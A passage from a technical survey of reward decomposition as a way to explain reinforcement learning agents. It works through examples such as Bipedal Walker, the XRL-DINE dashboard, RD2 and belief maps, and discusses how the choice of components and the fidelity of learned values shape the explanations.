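This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the two networks learned from the same flights and differed only in the input. The error without the input is also close to the 6 points expected from a constant prediction. However, the experiment tested predictions, not flying, and the agent already landed successfully without the input. A similar gap could matter more in a task where the agent must still make important decisions while it waits for the reward.

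### A falling penalty that discouraged walking

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the two-legged robot's reward has four components: forward progress, head steadiness, movement effort and falling. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk. MacGlashan and colleagues found that early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than forward progress. In many episodes the robot did not move, and both its predicted and actual progress were close to zero. As it improved, forward progress became the stronger influence. They concluded that the falling penalty had initially discouraged the robot from trying to walk.

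To test this, they gave the falling penalty a weight of 0.01 at first and gradually raised it to 1. Over the first 200,000 training steps, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress than robots with a constant weight of 1, in a comparison based on ten trials. (It is unclear how gradual the change was. The paper's formula brings the weight above 0.99 within 7,000 training steps, but its text gives about a million steps for the weight to get close to 1.)

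The extra progress supports the diagnosis. With the changing weight, forward progress also had more influence than falling, starting early in training. This adds little evidence, though, because a weight of 0.01 by itself makes the penalty's influence a hundred times smaller.

Early predictions about falling are often wrong, and the lower weight may also have helped by keeping these errors from affecting the actor. If so, the robots improved partly because they learned from better information, not only because they were freer to explore. Either way, the benefit was a faster start, since SAC-D eventually learned a good policy with the ordinary weight too.

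MacGlashan and colleagues also plotted influence during a single episode of a trained robot. Forward progress had more influence than the falling penalty except at two points. The first was when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and forward progress became dominant again once the robot regained its balance. The second was when an obstacle stopped it from moving forward. They took the second case to mean that a robot that can't advance prefers standing to falling. They suggested more exploration if the obstacle is passable, but don't report trying this.

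### XRL-DINE and a web application under load

In simulators like these, a developer can pause at any state and study the chart, but a program that runs for weeks makes too many decisions to examine each one this way. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, a dashboard that picks out the decisions worth examining in self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings while it runs. Saulières lists the paper among six works that combine reward decomposition with other explanation methods.

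XRL-DINE uses drQ's update to learn the component values and displays three kinds of information:

- **Important interactions** are decisions where a component has a clear favourite action but the agent chooses a different one. The developer sets how clear the preference must be.
- **Extremes** are moments when every available action is predicted to lead to a better state, or every action to a worse one. XRL-DINE trains a separate network to predict these next states. It looks for extremes in the total value and in each component.
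- **Dominance charts** show the component values of every action. A second version subtracts the value of each component's worst action, which makes all the bars positive and leaves the differences between actions unchanged.

Feit and colleagues applied XRL-DINE to SWIM, a simulated web application with real-world traffic data. The agent can add or remove a server, or change the dimmer, which sets how many requests receive optional content such as recommendations. Optional content increases revenue but takes more computing power. The reward's three components are user satisfaction (weight 4), revenue (weight 2), and running costs (weight 1).

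In the main example, the number of requests rises over a few steps. The agent had already begun to cut its servers from ten to eight, and it lowers the dimmer from 0.1 to 0. It then makes no changes for seven steps, although the revenue component favours adding a server for most of that time. Just before the agent adds one, the chart shows that making no change is only slightly better than adding a server. User satisfaction contributes most to the choice to make no change, but it outweighs revenue only when combined with a small advantage in running costs.

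Feit and colleagues conclude that the agent gives up revenue to satisfy users and lower costs. A developer who dislikes this strategy could change the reward's weights or components, but Feit and colleagues don't report trying this. The developer also couldn't predict the result from the chart, because a new reward would produce a different policy.

The agent's choice may also have other causes. Feit and colleagues gave all three components a penalty for any change, so part of the user satisfaction bar for making no change comes from avoiding that penalty. They also point out that a new server takes time to start, while lowering the dimmer speeds up the application immediately, which might make the agent favour the dimmer.

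Across 62,000 steps, the share of decisions marked as important ranged from almost none to all, depending on the threshold the developer set. Developers can therefore control how much the XRL-DINE dashboard displays, but this result doesn't show that the dashboard selects the most useful decisions. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023) examines how well people can use XRL-DINE.

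### Wireless networks and water tanks

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* applies reward decomposition to a simulated 5G network that serves three users of virtual reality or cloud gaming. Each user has an agent that sets their data rate, and the reward has components for delay, the share of packets delivered, and data rate. For each component, all agents receive the worst-off user's score. The component values indicated that packet delivery contributed most to good performance.

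The researchers then built an adaptive version of their agents that uses the reward components and the network's gradients to choose better actions. Compared with an existing method that adjusts packet size, the best version reduced delay by up to 33.3% and packet loss by up to 67.9%. These gains show that the complete system works well, but they don't test the finding about packet delivery, because the two systems differ in much more than how they treat that component.

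In the four-tank test in *TalkToAgent*, the agent's actions change but its reward and training stay the same. The agent controls two pumps to keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. Its reward has a component for each tank's error and a small penalty for abrupt changes in pump voltage. After one change of targets, the level in the first tank initially moved away from its target, which an operator could mistake for a fault. The expected rewards for each component suggested that the agent was correcting the second tank first and would then reduce both errors together.

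*TalkToAgent* simulated what would happen if the pumps did the opposite. The first tank's movement in the wrong direction shrank, but the second tank's grew, and overall control got worse. This supports the view that the agent accepted a temporary error in one tank to control the other. It doesn't show that the agent made the best choice, since the simulation compared its behaviour with only one alternative.

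## How the explanation depends on the chosen components

In the four-tank test, the chart had a separate component for each tank, so an engineer could see the agent accept a temporary error in one tank to correct the other. The language model that wrote the split could just as well have combined both tanks' errors into one component called "water level". The agent would have behaved identically, because it had already learned from the total reward. But the chart would have had one bar for both tanks, and the engineer couldn't have seen the trade-off.

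### One reward, endlessly many splits

Any reward can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and Grimm and Singh (2019) point out in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* that many of these decompositions are uninteresting. For example, a designer could divide the reward equally among the components or assign all of it to one. Both splits add up to the original reward. In the barrel example, dividing the reward equally between two components would give swerving an advantage of +1 in each, which only restates the total difference of +2.

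In fact, adding up correctly puts no limit at all on what the bars can show. Suppose an agent has a fixed policy π, and someone wants its component values to be h₁(s,a), h₂(s,a) and so on. These can be any numbers, provided that they add up to the total action value Q^π(s,a) and are zero once the episode has ended. The following rewards produce them:

R_c(s,a) = h_c(s,a) − γ E[ h_c(s′,a′) ].

Here a′ is the action that π takes in the next state. Each component's reward is its desired value now minus its expected discounted value one step later, so the expected discounted sum of that component's rewards is exactly h_c(s,a). The component rewards add up to Q^π(s,a) − γ E[Q^π(s′,a′)], which is the original reward R(s,a).

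Any list of bars with the right total is therefore the correct RDX for some split of the reward. Under one split, the RDX shows +2 for fuel and 0 for everything else, as if the car swerves around the barrel purely to save fuel. But the "fuel" rewards in that split would have little to do with burning fuel. So an explanation needs component rewards that follow events a person would recognize from the components' names, and the mathematics can't provide that.

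### Regrouping the same reasons

Different sensible splits of the reward can also give different explanations. For the car that can overtake a slower one, the differences are +6 for progress, +4 for race position, +1 for tyre wear, −7 for crash and −0.5 for fuel. The MSX sets progress and position against crash. If the designer combines position and crash into a "race result" component, since both affect where the car finishes, the merged bar is 4 − 7 = −3. The total disadvantage falls from 7.5 to 3.5, which progress alone outweighs, so the MSX becomes progress (+6) against race result (−3). It no longer gives position as a reason or shows the 7-point crash risk.

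Other groupings give other explanations for the same decision:

| Components | Advantages in the MSX | Disadvantages in the MSX |
|---|---|---|
| All five separate | progress +6, position +4 | crash −7 |
| Position and crash merged | progress +6 | race result −3 |
| Progress and crash merged | position +4 | progress and crash −1 |
| Crash split equally over ten stretches of track | progress +6, position +4 | nine stretches, −0.7 each |

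The second and third rows differ on whether the car overtakes for progress or for position. The last row splits one danger across nine bars. The full RDX has the same problem, since a merged bar hides any differences that cancel out within it.

An engineer who has fine-grained component values can add them up into coarser groups, but can't recover the fine values from the coarse ones. This is a reason to learn many components and group them only for display. The grouping is exact as long as all the components describe the same policy, as they do under drQ. However, more components give the network more to learn, and the benchmark tests of SAC-D used at most nine.

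Regrouping the components doesn't change a drQ agent that keeps its values in a table, because the total follows ordinary Q-learning however the designer divides the reward. It does change an HRA agent, which becomes ordinary Q-learning and loses its attractors if the designer merges all its components into one. Neural networks may also learn differently with different outputs. In these cases, the charts for two groupings can differ because the agents differ.

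Some reward decompositions were not designed to explain an agent's choices. Log Q-learning, for example, stores values on a logarithmic scale, which cannot represent negative numbers. As Fatemi and Tavakoli describe, it therefore uses one component for positive rewards and one for negative rewards. A bar chart of these components would show whether an action gains more or loses less, but not what it gains or loses.

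### Transfers that leave the comparison unchanged

Two designers may agree on the names of the components but disagree about where a particular reward belongs. Some of these disagreements don't affect the RDX. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with Φ = 0 in states that end the episode. Suppose the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the progress reward at every step and subtracts the same amount from the crash reward. Over the whole future, the amount added to progress is

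[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The Φ terms for each later state cancel, leaving only Φ(s) for the starting state. That state is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so every action's progress value falls by Φ(s) and its crash value rises by Φ(s). The differences between actions stay the same, and so does the MSX. Influence doesn't change either, because Φ(s) has no gradient with respect to the action.

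The component values do change. With Φ = 4 in the state with the barrel, progress becomes 4 for swerving and 5 for holding straight, and crash becomes +3 for swerving and −1 for holding straight. The bars are still −1 for progress and +4 for crash, but the crash component now has a positive value for swerving, which would indicate a learning error in an ordinary penalty.

No other kind of transfer preserves the differences between actions in every state. To preserve them, a component's value must change by the same amount for all actions in a state. If that amount is −Φ(s), then by the formula for R_c above, the transferred reward must equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on average.

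A transfer that depends on where the agent goes can change which components favor an action. Suppose swerving puts the car in the outer lane for three steps, and the designer moves 1 point from fuel to progress for each step in that lane. Ignoring discounting, the progress difference goes from −1 to +2 and the fuel difference from −1 to −4. The crash bar stays at +4 and the total at +2. The car drives as before, but the chart now shows progress as one reason for swerving.

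### What Lunar Lander's shaping bars measure

This algebra affects how to interpret the finding that shaping rewards dominate the lander's decisions. Gym's code for Lunar Lander gives each state a score: −100 times the distance to the pad, −100 times the speed, −100 times the tilt, and +10 for each leg on the ground. At each step except the last, the reward is the change in this score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). On the last step, the reward is only the +100 for landing or the −100 for crashing.

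This shaping reward is missing only the discount factor γ from the form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the code used γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set Φ to zero at the end of each episode, every shaping component would have the value −Φ(s) for all actions. Because the bars show differences between actions, all shaping bars would then be zero in every decision, even if the agent could not have learned to land without the shaping rewards.

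Without the γ, the discounted sum of the hints is

(1 − γ) Σ_t γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t) + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where t runs from 1 to T − 1 and s_T is the last state for which the code pays a hint. The weights on the future states add up to 1, so the first two terms are a weighted average of the scores still to come. The last term is the same for every action. The speed bar is therefore 100 times the difference in average future speed, with the slower action ahead. In a long flight with γ = 0.99, the next 100 steps carry 63% of the weight.

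Suppose firing the main engine slows the lander by 0.1, in the code's units, for 20 steps and has no effect afterward. Those steps carry about 18% of the weight, so the speed bar is about +1.8. If the agent would land safely either way, the crash and landing bars are close to zero, and speed dominates the chart. Those 1.8 points are a real part of the agent's preference, but they measure how fast the lander will fly for a while, and the bar would disappear if the code included the missing γ and set the final score to zero. The bar therefore isn't evidence that the agent puts a gentle approach ahead of a safe landing.

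### Labels and rewards that are not sums

A component's name only summarizes the code that computes it. In Feit and colleagues' web application, for example, a developer couldn't tell from the label "user satisfaction" that the component included a penalty for changing settings. The chart could show each component's formula with its name, or the designer could make the penalty a separate component.

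Some rewards have no natural components because they multiply quantities instead of adding them. Suppose a driver's reward is its speed times a score for being in the right lane. One action leads to a speed of 3 and a lane score of 2, for a reward of 6. Another leads to 1 and 1, for a reward of 1. How the advantage of 5 is divided depends on which quantity is changed first, and the reward function doesn't determine that order. Starting from the second action's values, changing the speed first adds 2, and then changing the lane score adds 3. If the lane score is changed first, it adds 1 and the speed adds 4.

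The designer can avoid the problem by keeping the product as a single component, which MacGlashan and colleagues' definition allows. The agent's values will then add up correctly, but the explanation can't separate speed from lane.

### Rewards an agent can collect independently

Several teams have tried using a rule to find the components instead of having the designer choose them. Most wanted faster learning rather than explanations, so they seldom tested whether a person could understand the components.

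Grimm and Singh look for components that an agent can collect independently. A policy that is best for one component should collect plenty of that reward and little of any other. They train a network to divide the reward so as to maximize

J = Σ_i E[ U_i under π_i ] − Σ_{i≠j} E[ U_i under π_j ],

where U_i is the expected discounted sum of component i and π_i is the best policy for that component alone. The first sum prevents empty components, and the second penalizes overlap. The network outputs a share for each component, and the shares always add up to 1. After each change in the shares, the policies need further training, which the method does with a separate DQN for each component. It also has to run several policies from the same state, so it works only in simulators that can return to a chosen state.

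Grimm and Singh first tested their method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With two components, the network divided the grid into halves. With three, it grouped the top two corners and separated the bottom two. With four, it gave each corner its own component. The result depends on how many components the designer asks for. It must also depend on chance, because the grid is symmetrical, so left and right halves should score as well as top and bottom. Some runs failed by putting all four corners into one component. They reduced this problem by giving more weight to the weakest component, and kept the best of four runs.

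They then divided the rewards of the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest into two, three, five or eight components. To see what the components meant, they let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and marked where each reward arrived. The components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. A person can name these regions, but a label like "points scored on the left" doesn't show whether the agent was shooting enemies or rescuing divers.

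The learned components did have a practical use. When another agent could choose between the components' policies instead of single moves, its scores in Seaquest and Assault rose faster than DQN's but levelled off lower.

The network almost always assigned a reward to one component instead of dividing it. On a scale where 1 means no division, the average scores were between 0.94 and 0.995. This makes each reward easy to trace. But the shares are always fractions of the total, so the method can't separate a gain from a loss in the same step. If an agent gains 2 points and loses 2 at once, every component receives 0.

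### Two channels in a submarine game

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that doesn't need to reset the game. The agent learns the probabilities of different returns instead of only the average return. It has two or three outputs, called channels, and each predicts a distribution for its part of the return. The agent treats these distributions as independent when it combines them into one for the total return, and it learns only from the total reward. An extra training term finds the best action for each channel and increases the difference between the predicted outcomes of these actions, which discourages the network from dividing the return equally among the channels.

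On six Atari games, the method did better than Rainbow, an advanced variant of DQN, with results averaged over three random seeds. The clearest example of a meaningful split is Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine. One channel supplied most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with rescued divers and refilled its oxygen, and the other supplied most of it when the submarine shot sharks. When Lin and colleagues selected actions using only the second channel, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen.

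The channels clearly favour different behaviour, but Lin and colleagues guessed their names after training by looking at example games. They didn't check how often each channel matched the game's actual sources of points. Surfacing saves the divers, refills the oxygen and brings the submarine to the top of the screen at the same time, so the first channel could represent any of these. Lin and colleagues sometimes describe it as rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and sometimes as surviving and rescuing divers.

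The method also never learns the component rewards directly. Lin and colleagues recover them by taking a channel's predicted return and subtracting γ times its prediction at the next step, and they call the component rewards "arbitrary". The same formula can turn any set of numbers into valid component values, so the fact that the recovered rewards add up to the points in the game is no evidence that the split is meaningful.

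### Components that use different parts of the state

In *RD2*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) look at what each reward component depends on. In their small test world, Monster-Treasure, an agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. The treasure reward depends only on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster penalty depends only on the positions of the agent and the monster. If each component were instead half of the total reward, both would depend on all three positions.

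RD2 requires each component to use as little information about the state as possible, and to use some information that the others don't. A network learns a mask for each component, which sets how much of each input gets through, and predicts the component's reward from the masked input. The training objective favors predictions that add up to the true total reward, small masks, and masks that differ from one another.

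The network found the right masks in Monster-Treasure, although it learned only from the total reward. When the agent reached the treasure and the monster in the same step, the total was 0, and the network predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. These components are easy to name because each mask picks out one object besides the agent.

The channels separated the rewards less cleanly on Atari games, where the masks select parts of an image. In the driving game UpNDown, jumping on a car earns 2 points and hitting a flag earns 3. In one example of each event, the two channels predicted 1.98 and 0.03 for the car, and 0.13 and 2.85 for the flag. In Gopher, filling a hole earns 0.15 and catching the gopher earns 0.8. The channel for holes also received about a quarter of the reward for catching the gopher, so a bar labelled "holes" would include part of that reward.

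The channels have no fixed order either. Lin and colleagues note that swapping two channels gives an equally good split, so someone has to work out again what each channel represents after each training run. In the paper's reward predictions for UpNDown, the first channel represents cars and the second flags, but its description of which pixels each channel uses reverses them. This may be a mistake, or the two results may come from different runs.

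In the published NeurIPS reviews of *RD2* (2020), one reviewer criticizes the method as "dynamics-blind" because it accounts for what predicts a reward but not for how the environment changes. Another asks whether spare channels would stay empty if there were more channels than sources of reward.

RD2's second requirement also creates a problem for explanation, because people often give different names to rewards that depend on the same objects. If race position and crashes both depend only on where the two cars are, RD2 cannot give them separate components. It would have to merge the +4 and the −7, and that merger hid the crash risk in the overtaking example.

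Lin and colleagues used drQ's update to train a value for each RD2 channel. Once the reward predictions had improved, the agents learned faster than both Rainbow and the earlier distributional method. A split can evidently help agents learn even when its parts have no clear names.

### Linking components to what the agent observes

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses masks to identify which parts of the input led to each component's value. The value alone may show that the agent expects points for catching the gopher, but not which part of the screen produced that prediction. The method learns a mask for each component. What passes through the mask must be sufficient to predict the component's reward, contain nothing unnecessary, and contain little information about the other rewards.

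The method is also meant to remove details that don't affect the reward, such as the on-screen score. It alters these details and trains the network to produce the same internal description as before. Ordinary heat maps lack this safeguard. Lu and colleagues cite a study of the game Breakout in which a heat map seemed to show an agent aiming at a tunnel through the bricks, but the highlighted area vanished when the researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel.

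In principle, the method can also learn the component rewards, by requiring their predictions to add up to the total reward. But learning the split and the policy together is difficult, because a poor policy provides poor examples for learning the split, and a poor split makes the policy harder to improve. Lu and colleagues therefore assume known component rewards in their Q-learning tests. They conclude from a toy task and several visual tasks that the masks make explanations more informative, though the designer still has to name the components.

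A mask that works for a reward can also fail for its long-term value. For example, the pedal may be enough to predict how much fuel a car burns in the next step, but the car's fuel use over the whole race also depends on the other cars, because they affect when it will accelerate. The method has two versions, one based on rewards (R-Mask) and one on action values (Q-Mask). Q-Mask is the relevant version for an RDX, which compares long-term values.

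### Predicting features instead of rewards

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern have the user define features of the future in terms that people already understand. For a racing car, these might be the number of cars it overtakes, the number of crashes and the amount of fuel. The agent predicts how much of each feature will follow an action, just as it would predict a component of the reward. A second network then combines the predictions into the action's total value.

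Because the method can combine its feature predictions non-linearly, it also works when the reward isn't a sum. But subtracting one action's predictions from the other's is no longer enough to explain the choice, since a difference of one crash has no fixed value in points. The explanation also needs attributions, which divide the difference in total value among the features. Integrated gradients, a standard way to calculate them, changes all the features together in many small steps, from the rejected action's predictions to the preferred action's. It credits each feature with the change in value that it causes along the way.

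For the driver that earns speed times lane score, the predictions go from (1, 1) to (3, 2). With u running from 0 to 1 along the way, speed is 1 + 2u and the lane score is 1 + u. The attributions are

speed: ∫ 2(1 + u) du = 3,

lane: ∫ (1 + 2u) du = 2.

The feature contributions add up to the full advantage of 5, so the MSX procedure can select the most important ones, as it does with reward components. Speed gets 3 points, halfway between the two earlier answers of 2 and 4. This is a reasonable compromise, but it comes from the decision to change both features at the same rate.

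People choose the features in this method, so they can name every part of the explanation, and they can check a prediction by counting what happens. The explanation still depends on their choice, now of features instead of components, because a different list would give different bars. The combining network is also hard to interpret. It may give fuel a large attribution because the car is rewarded for saving fuel, or because low fuel use often means the race ended early in a crash.

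### Shape and colour for a robot arm

In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) base their components on visible properties of objects. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to pick up cubes from a table in a set order of colours and leave the bowls. In another, a flying robot looks for a flat place to land that isn't grey.

The robot sees the scene as an overhead image with depth. Each pixel stands for one action, such as picking up whatever is at that point. For each component, a network produces a map with a value for every pixel. The program adds the maps, chooses the pixel with the highest total, and trains each network with drQ's update. The explanation compares this pixel with the best pixel on each component's map. For example, the robot chose a blue cube over a purple bowl, which had a better colour but the wrong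 shape, and over a green cube, which had the right shape but a worse colour.

In the picking task, 90.9% of the robot's choices earned the highest possible reward, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, so splitting the reward into components didn't reduce performance. Lu and colleagues used sentence templates and ChatGPT to turn the component values into explanations in words. They call these explanations easy to understand but didn't test them with people.

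A reader needs to know how the robot earns the rewards, even though "shape" and "colour" are much clearer names than "channel 1". The colour reward follows the order of the rainbow, from 0 for red to 1 for purple, so a positive colour bar means "closer to purple". The shape reward is 1 for any cube, but in one example the shape value was 0.75 for a red cube and 0.43 for a blue one. The shape value must therefore include something besides shape, such as rewards from later picks or the network's errors.

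The same example contains a mistake. The prompt for ChatGPT listed the chosen cube as worse than another blue cube by 0.02 for colour and 0.09 for shape, although its total was higher by 0.07. The shape difference should have been +0.09. The bars in an RDX should add up to the difference in total, so checking their sum would have caught the mistake.

Properties like these work well when the task is already about them. Designers still have to find the properties themselves, and Lu and colleagues leave automating this step to future work, possibly based on RD2.

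### A split written by a language model

*TalkToAgent* uses a language model instead of a designer to choose and name the reward components. After training, the model rewrites the reward code to separate them. If the new code fails to run, a second model suggests corrections and the first one tries again. Because the model can draw on ordinary language and the purpose of the system, its names are likely to be ones an operator would use.

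The four-tank system was an easy test because its reward code already added up three terms, and the model only had to separate and name them. If the reward were a product or a long function with many conditions, the model would have to determine which parts belong together.

*TalkToAgent* tested how accurately GPT-4.1 matched questions to the right kind of explanation (about 97% of 90 questions) and how reliably the system wrote alternative policies, but not whether the split reward was correct. The system has an evaluator model for checking code, but the evaluator's published prompt mentions only alternative policies. A reward function that ran without errors but left out a term could therefore go unnoticed.

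An engineer could find such mistakes by running the original function and the new one on the same recorded steps and comparing the totals. This comparison wouldn't catch a split that adds up correctly but has misleading names, or one that merges two terms the operator needs to see separately. The engineer could also ask the model for several splits and compare the explanations. If the bars show different reasons, as they did for the overtaking car, the engineer would have to check the reward code to decide which grouping fits the operator's question.

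## Whether the explanation matches the learned policy

A chart with well-chosen components can still misrepresent the agent. An explanation has fidelity to the choice rule if the agent chooses its actions by the numbers in the chart, and fidelity to outcomes if those numbers match the rewards that the agent's policy goes on to collect. It can be accurate in one of these senses and badly wrong in the other. Neither kind of fidelity concerns the computation inside the network that produces the numbers, which isn't in the chart.

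### The numbers behind the choice

Explanations of HRA, drSARSA and drQ agents are faithful to the choice rule by construction. The agent adds up each action's component values and takes the action with the highest sum, so a chart of these values shows why it chose that action, even if the values are wrong. The only exceptions are random moves during exploration, which don't depend on the values.

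In an actor-critic agent, the actor picks the action, and the critic's component values influence that choice only through the actor's training. In the earlier example with a steering and a pedal position, the actor chose (0.4, 0.3), although the critic's best action was (0.08, 0.06). An RDX comparing the two shows +0.56 for progress and −2.16 for crash, so the critic values the chosen action 1.6 points lower than the alternative. There is no MSX because the advantage in progress doesn't outweigh the disadvantage in crash. The RDX's bars can't show why the actor chose that action, which is that training hadn't yet moved it to the critic's best action.

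SAC-D has two critics, and its actor learns from whichever predicts the lower total, so a chart of the other critic's values would show numbers that didn't guide the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between a critic's predictions and the policy is weaker still when an algorithm improves its policy from actual returns instead. PPO relies partly on such returns, so one component of its critic could be inaccurate without much effect on how the agent acts.

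### A test against actual rewards

MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that component values are an agent's estimates, which may be wrong. In Cliffworld, for example, the values HRA acted on stayed far from the true values of its own policy.

Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate exact values in Cliffworld because the grid was small and they knew its rules. In a larger simulator, an engineer can estimate the values by running the agent:

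1. Stop all learning and fix the policy that the agent will use, normally without exploration.
2. Save a state s in the simulator, so that many runs can start from it.
3. Force the agent to take action a for one step, then let the fixed policy choose every later action.
4. Discount each component's rewards by the time they arrive and add them up.
5. Repeat this N times and average the sums, then do the same for the other action.

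The result for component c is

G_c(s,a) = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_t γ^t r_c,t,n,

where r_c,t,n is the reward in component c at step t of run n. As N grows, this average approaches Q_c^π(s,a), because it follows the definition of a component value directly. The runs don't have to go on forever. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

The forced first action is essential because an RDX also uses the value of a rejected action, while an ordinary recording of the agent's play shows only what followed the actions it chose. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their lander's predictions with the rewards it later collected and found that most components matched well, but they tested only actions that the lander took. An agent usually has less experience of the actions it rejects, so its values for them may be less accurate.

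The engineer can use the measured averages to check the learned values, the signs of the differences between actions, and the components in the MSX. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the overtaking example, the learned progress difference (+6) and the measured one (+7.6) have the same sign, but an MSX computed from the measured numbers would leave out race position.

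The result also depends on which policy the engineer holds fixed during the test. The cliff-path robot's drSARSA value for falling, about −2.2, would pass with exploration on, because the robot would then fall about as often as the value predicts, but it would fail with exploration off. Running the test both ways helps the engineer distinguish a learning error from a correct prediction about the wrong policy. For SAC-D, the engineer also has to calculate the entropy bonus from the actor's probabilities, because the environment's reward doesn't include it.

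All this requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. On a real road, forcing the agent to take the rejected action could make it drive into the barrel.

### How a small error reverses a bar

Accurate values don't guarantee accurate bars. Suppose the true values of two actions in one component are 50.4 and 50.1, so the first action has a small advantage. An error of 1 in the first value, only 2% of its size, turns the advantage into a larger disadvantage:

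| | First action | Second action | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 50.4 | 50.1 | +0.3 |
| First value 1 too low | 49.4 | 50.1 | −0.7 |
| Both values 1 too low | 49.4 | 49.1 | +0.3 |

In the last row, the values are less accurate overall, but the bar is exactly right because the errors cancel. Readers therefore can't tell from the average error in the values how many bars point the wrong way, unless that average is close to zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues measured this average in Cliffworld, where it was close to zero for drDQN. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a true bar of +0.3 will appear negative about 42% of the time.

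In reinforcement learning, two actions often have large values that differ only slightly, because the agent follows the same policy after the first step. If a bar in the chart is reversed, the agent may still choose the same action, since other components can favour it, but the chart will show a real advantage as a drawback.

Chance also makes such small differences hard to measure. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points from the return and happens in about 10% of runs, whichever action comes first. The returns then have a standard deviation of 30, so the engineer would need 180,000 runs for each action to measure the difference between the actions with a standard error of 0.1. Using the same random events for both actions reduces this number, because most pairs of runs will then either both crash or both avoid crashing. If only 1% of pairs end differently, about 10,000 pairs are enough. An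 engineer who can't run that many pairs should treat a bar of 0.3 as undecided.

### Whose future the published values describe

The update in the learning algorithm determines which policy the component values should match, so it is the first thing to check when reading a study that uses them. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used HRA to explain agents that drive on a simulated highway and play Ms. Pac-Man. Each component has its own output, and they state that the update uses each output individually. The values therefore assume a different future driver for each component. Other researchers made different choices:

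| Work | Next action in the update | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Septon and colleagues, highway and Ms. Pac-Man | best for each component alone | a separate one for each component |
| Lu and colleagues, robot arm and flying robot | best for the total | the greedy policy |
| Feit and colleagues, web application | best for the total | the greedy policy |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, SAC-D | drawn from the current actor | the actor, including its random choices |
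| *TalkToAgent*, water tanks | none, since it learns no component values | the trained actor, run in a simulator |

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition faithfully represents the agent's decision model, unlike heat maps that a separate method produces after training. This is true of how their agents choose actions, since the agents act on the sum of the values shown in the bars. But those values may not match the rewards the agents later receive.

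One of Septon and colleagues' highway agents, the "Good Citizen", earns 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Its lane-changing values are calculated as if the driver cared only about changing lanes. The agent has more to gain from keeping right, so the lane-changing bar can include rewards for many lane changes the car will never make. The bars may still show which rewards matter most in a decision. Septon and colleagues also checked that HRA learned about as well on the highway as training without decomposition, but a good score doesn't show that the separate values are correct.

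Using the action with the highest total value removes this fault, but it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the correct values. Checking the values learned for Lu and colleagues' robots and Feit and colleagues' web application would require the rollout test.

### What a trained value function leaves out

Some explanations list the states an agent expects to reach, such as the places a taxi will pass on its way to a passenger. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can recover these states from the action values of an agent trained in the ordinary way. Their theorem covers any problem with more than one optimal policy.

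The proof is a short counterexample. An agent at a starting point can go up or down. Going up leads to a junction where the upper exit gives a reward of 2 and the lower exit gives 1. Going down leads to a junction where the lower exit gives 2 and the upper exit gives 1. Without discounting, the agent can get 2 by either route, so the value of the starting point is 2 either way and doesn't indicate which junction the agent will visit. In a longer chain of such choices, the values of single actions have the same problem, since an action can lead to a point where the routes tie.

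This means the future can't be recovered from the values alone. Someone who also had a map of the junctions and the agent's rule for breaking ties could follow its best actions and list the states it would visit. But a map doesn't show which outcomes contributed to the values during training, which is what interests Yau and colleagues. A value of 5 might come from an outcome that always gave a reward of 5, or from outcomes that gave rewards of 0 and 10 equally often.

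Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. For every state and action, the program keeps a belief map, H(s,a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. Whenever the program updates an action value, it also updates the map:

H(s,a) ← (1 − α) H(s,a) + α ( 1_s,a + γ H(s′,a⁺) ).

Here 1_s,a adds one visit to the current state and action, and a⁺ is the action with the highest value in the next state. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing gives Q(s,a). If the table of action values and the map both start at zero, this equality holds throughout training, because every update mixes old and new information in the same proportions for both. In the junction problem, going up and going down have the same value but different maps, because one map includes a visit to the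 upper junction and the other a visit to the lower one.

Yau and colleagues point out that their method can be combined with a split by kind of reward. The same algebra shows how closely the two are related. If each component's reward depends only on the current state and action, then

Q_c(s,a) = Σ_x,b H(s,a)[x,b] R_c(x,b),

where H(s,a)[x,b] is the expected number of visits to state x with action b. This gives exactly the component values that drQ would have learned from the same experience, because both updates use the best action for the total. An engineer with a belief map could therefore divide the reward after training, try several groupings, and still see what the agent had predicted.

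Yau and colleagues use blackjack to show that an agent's predictions can differ from what actually happens. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experience. They compared the agents' belief maps for taking another card with a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. The poorly trained agent gave more weight to going bust, and it also stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map shows the mistaken prediction behind this caution, whereas a simulation with fair cards would show only how its games end.

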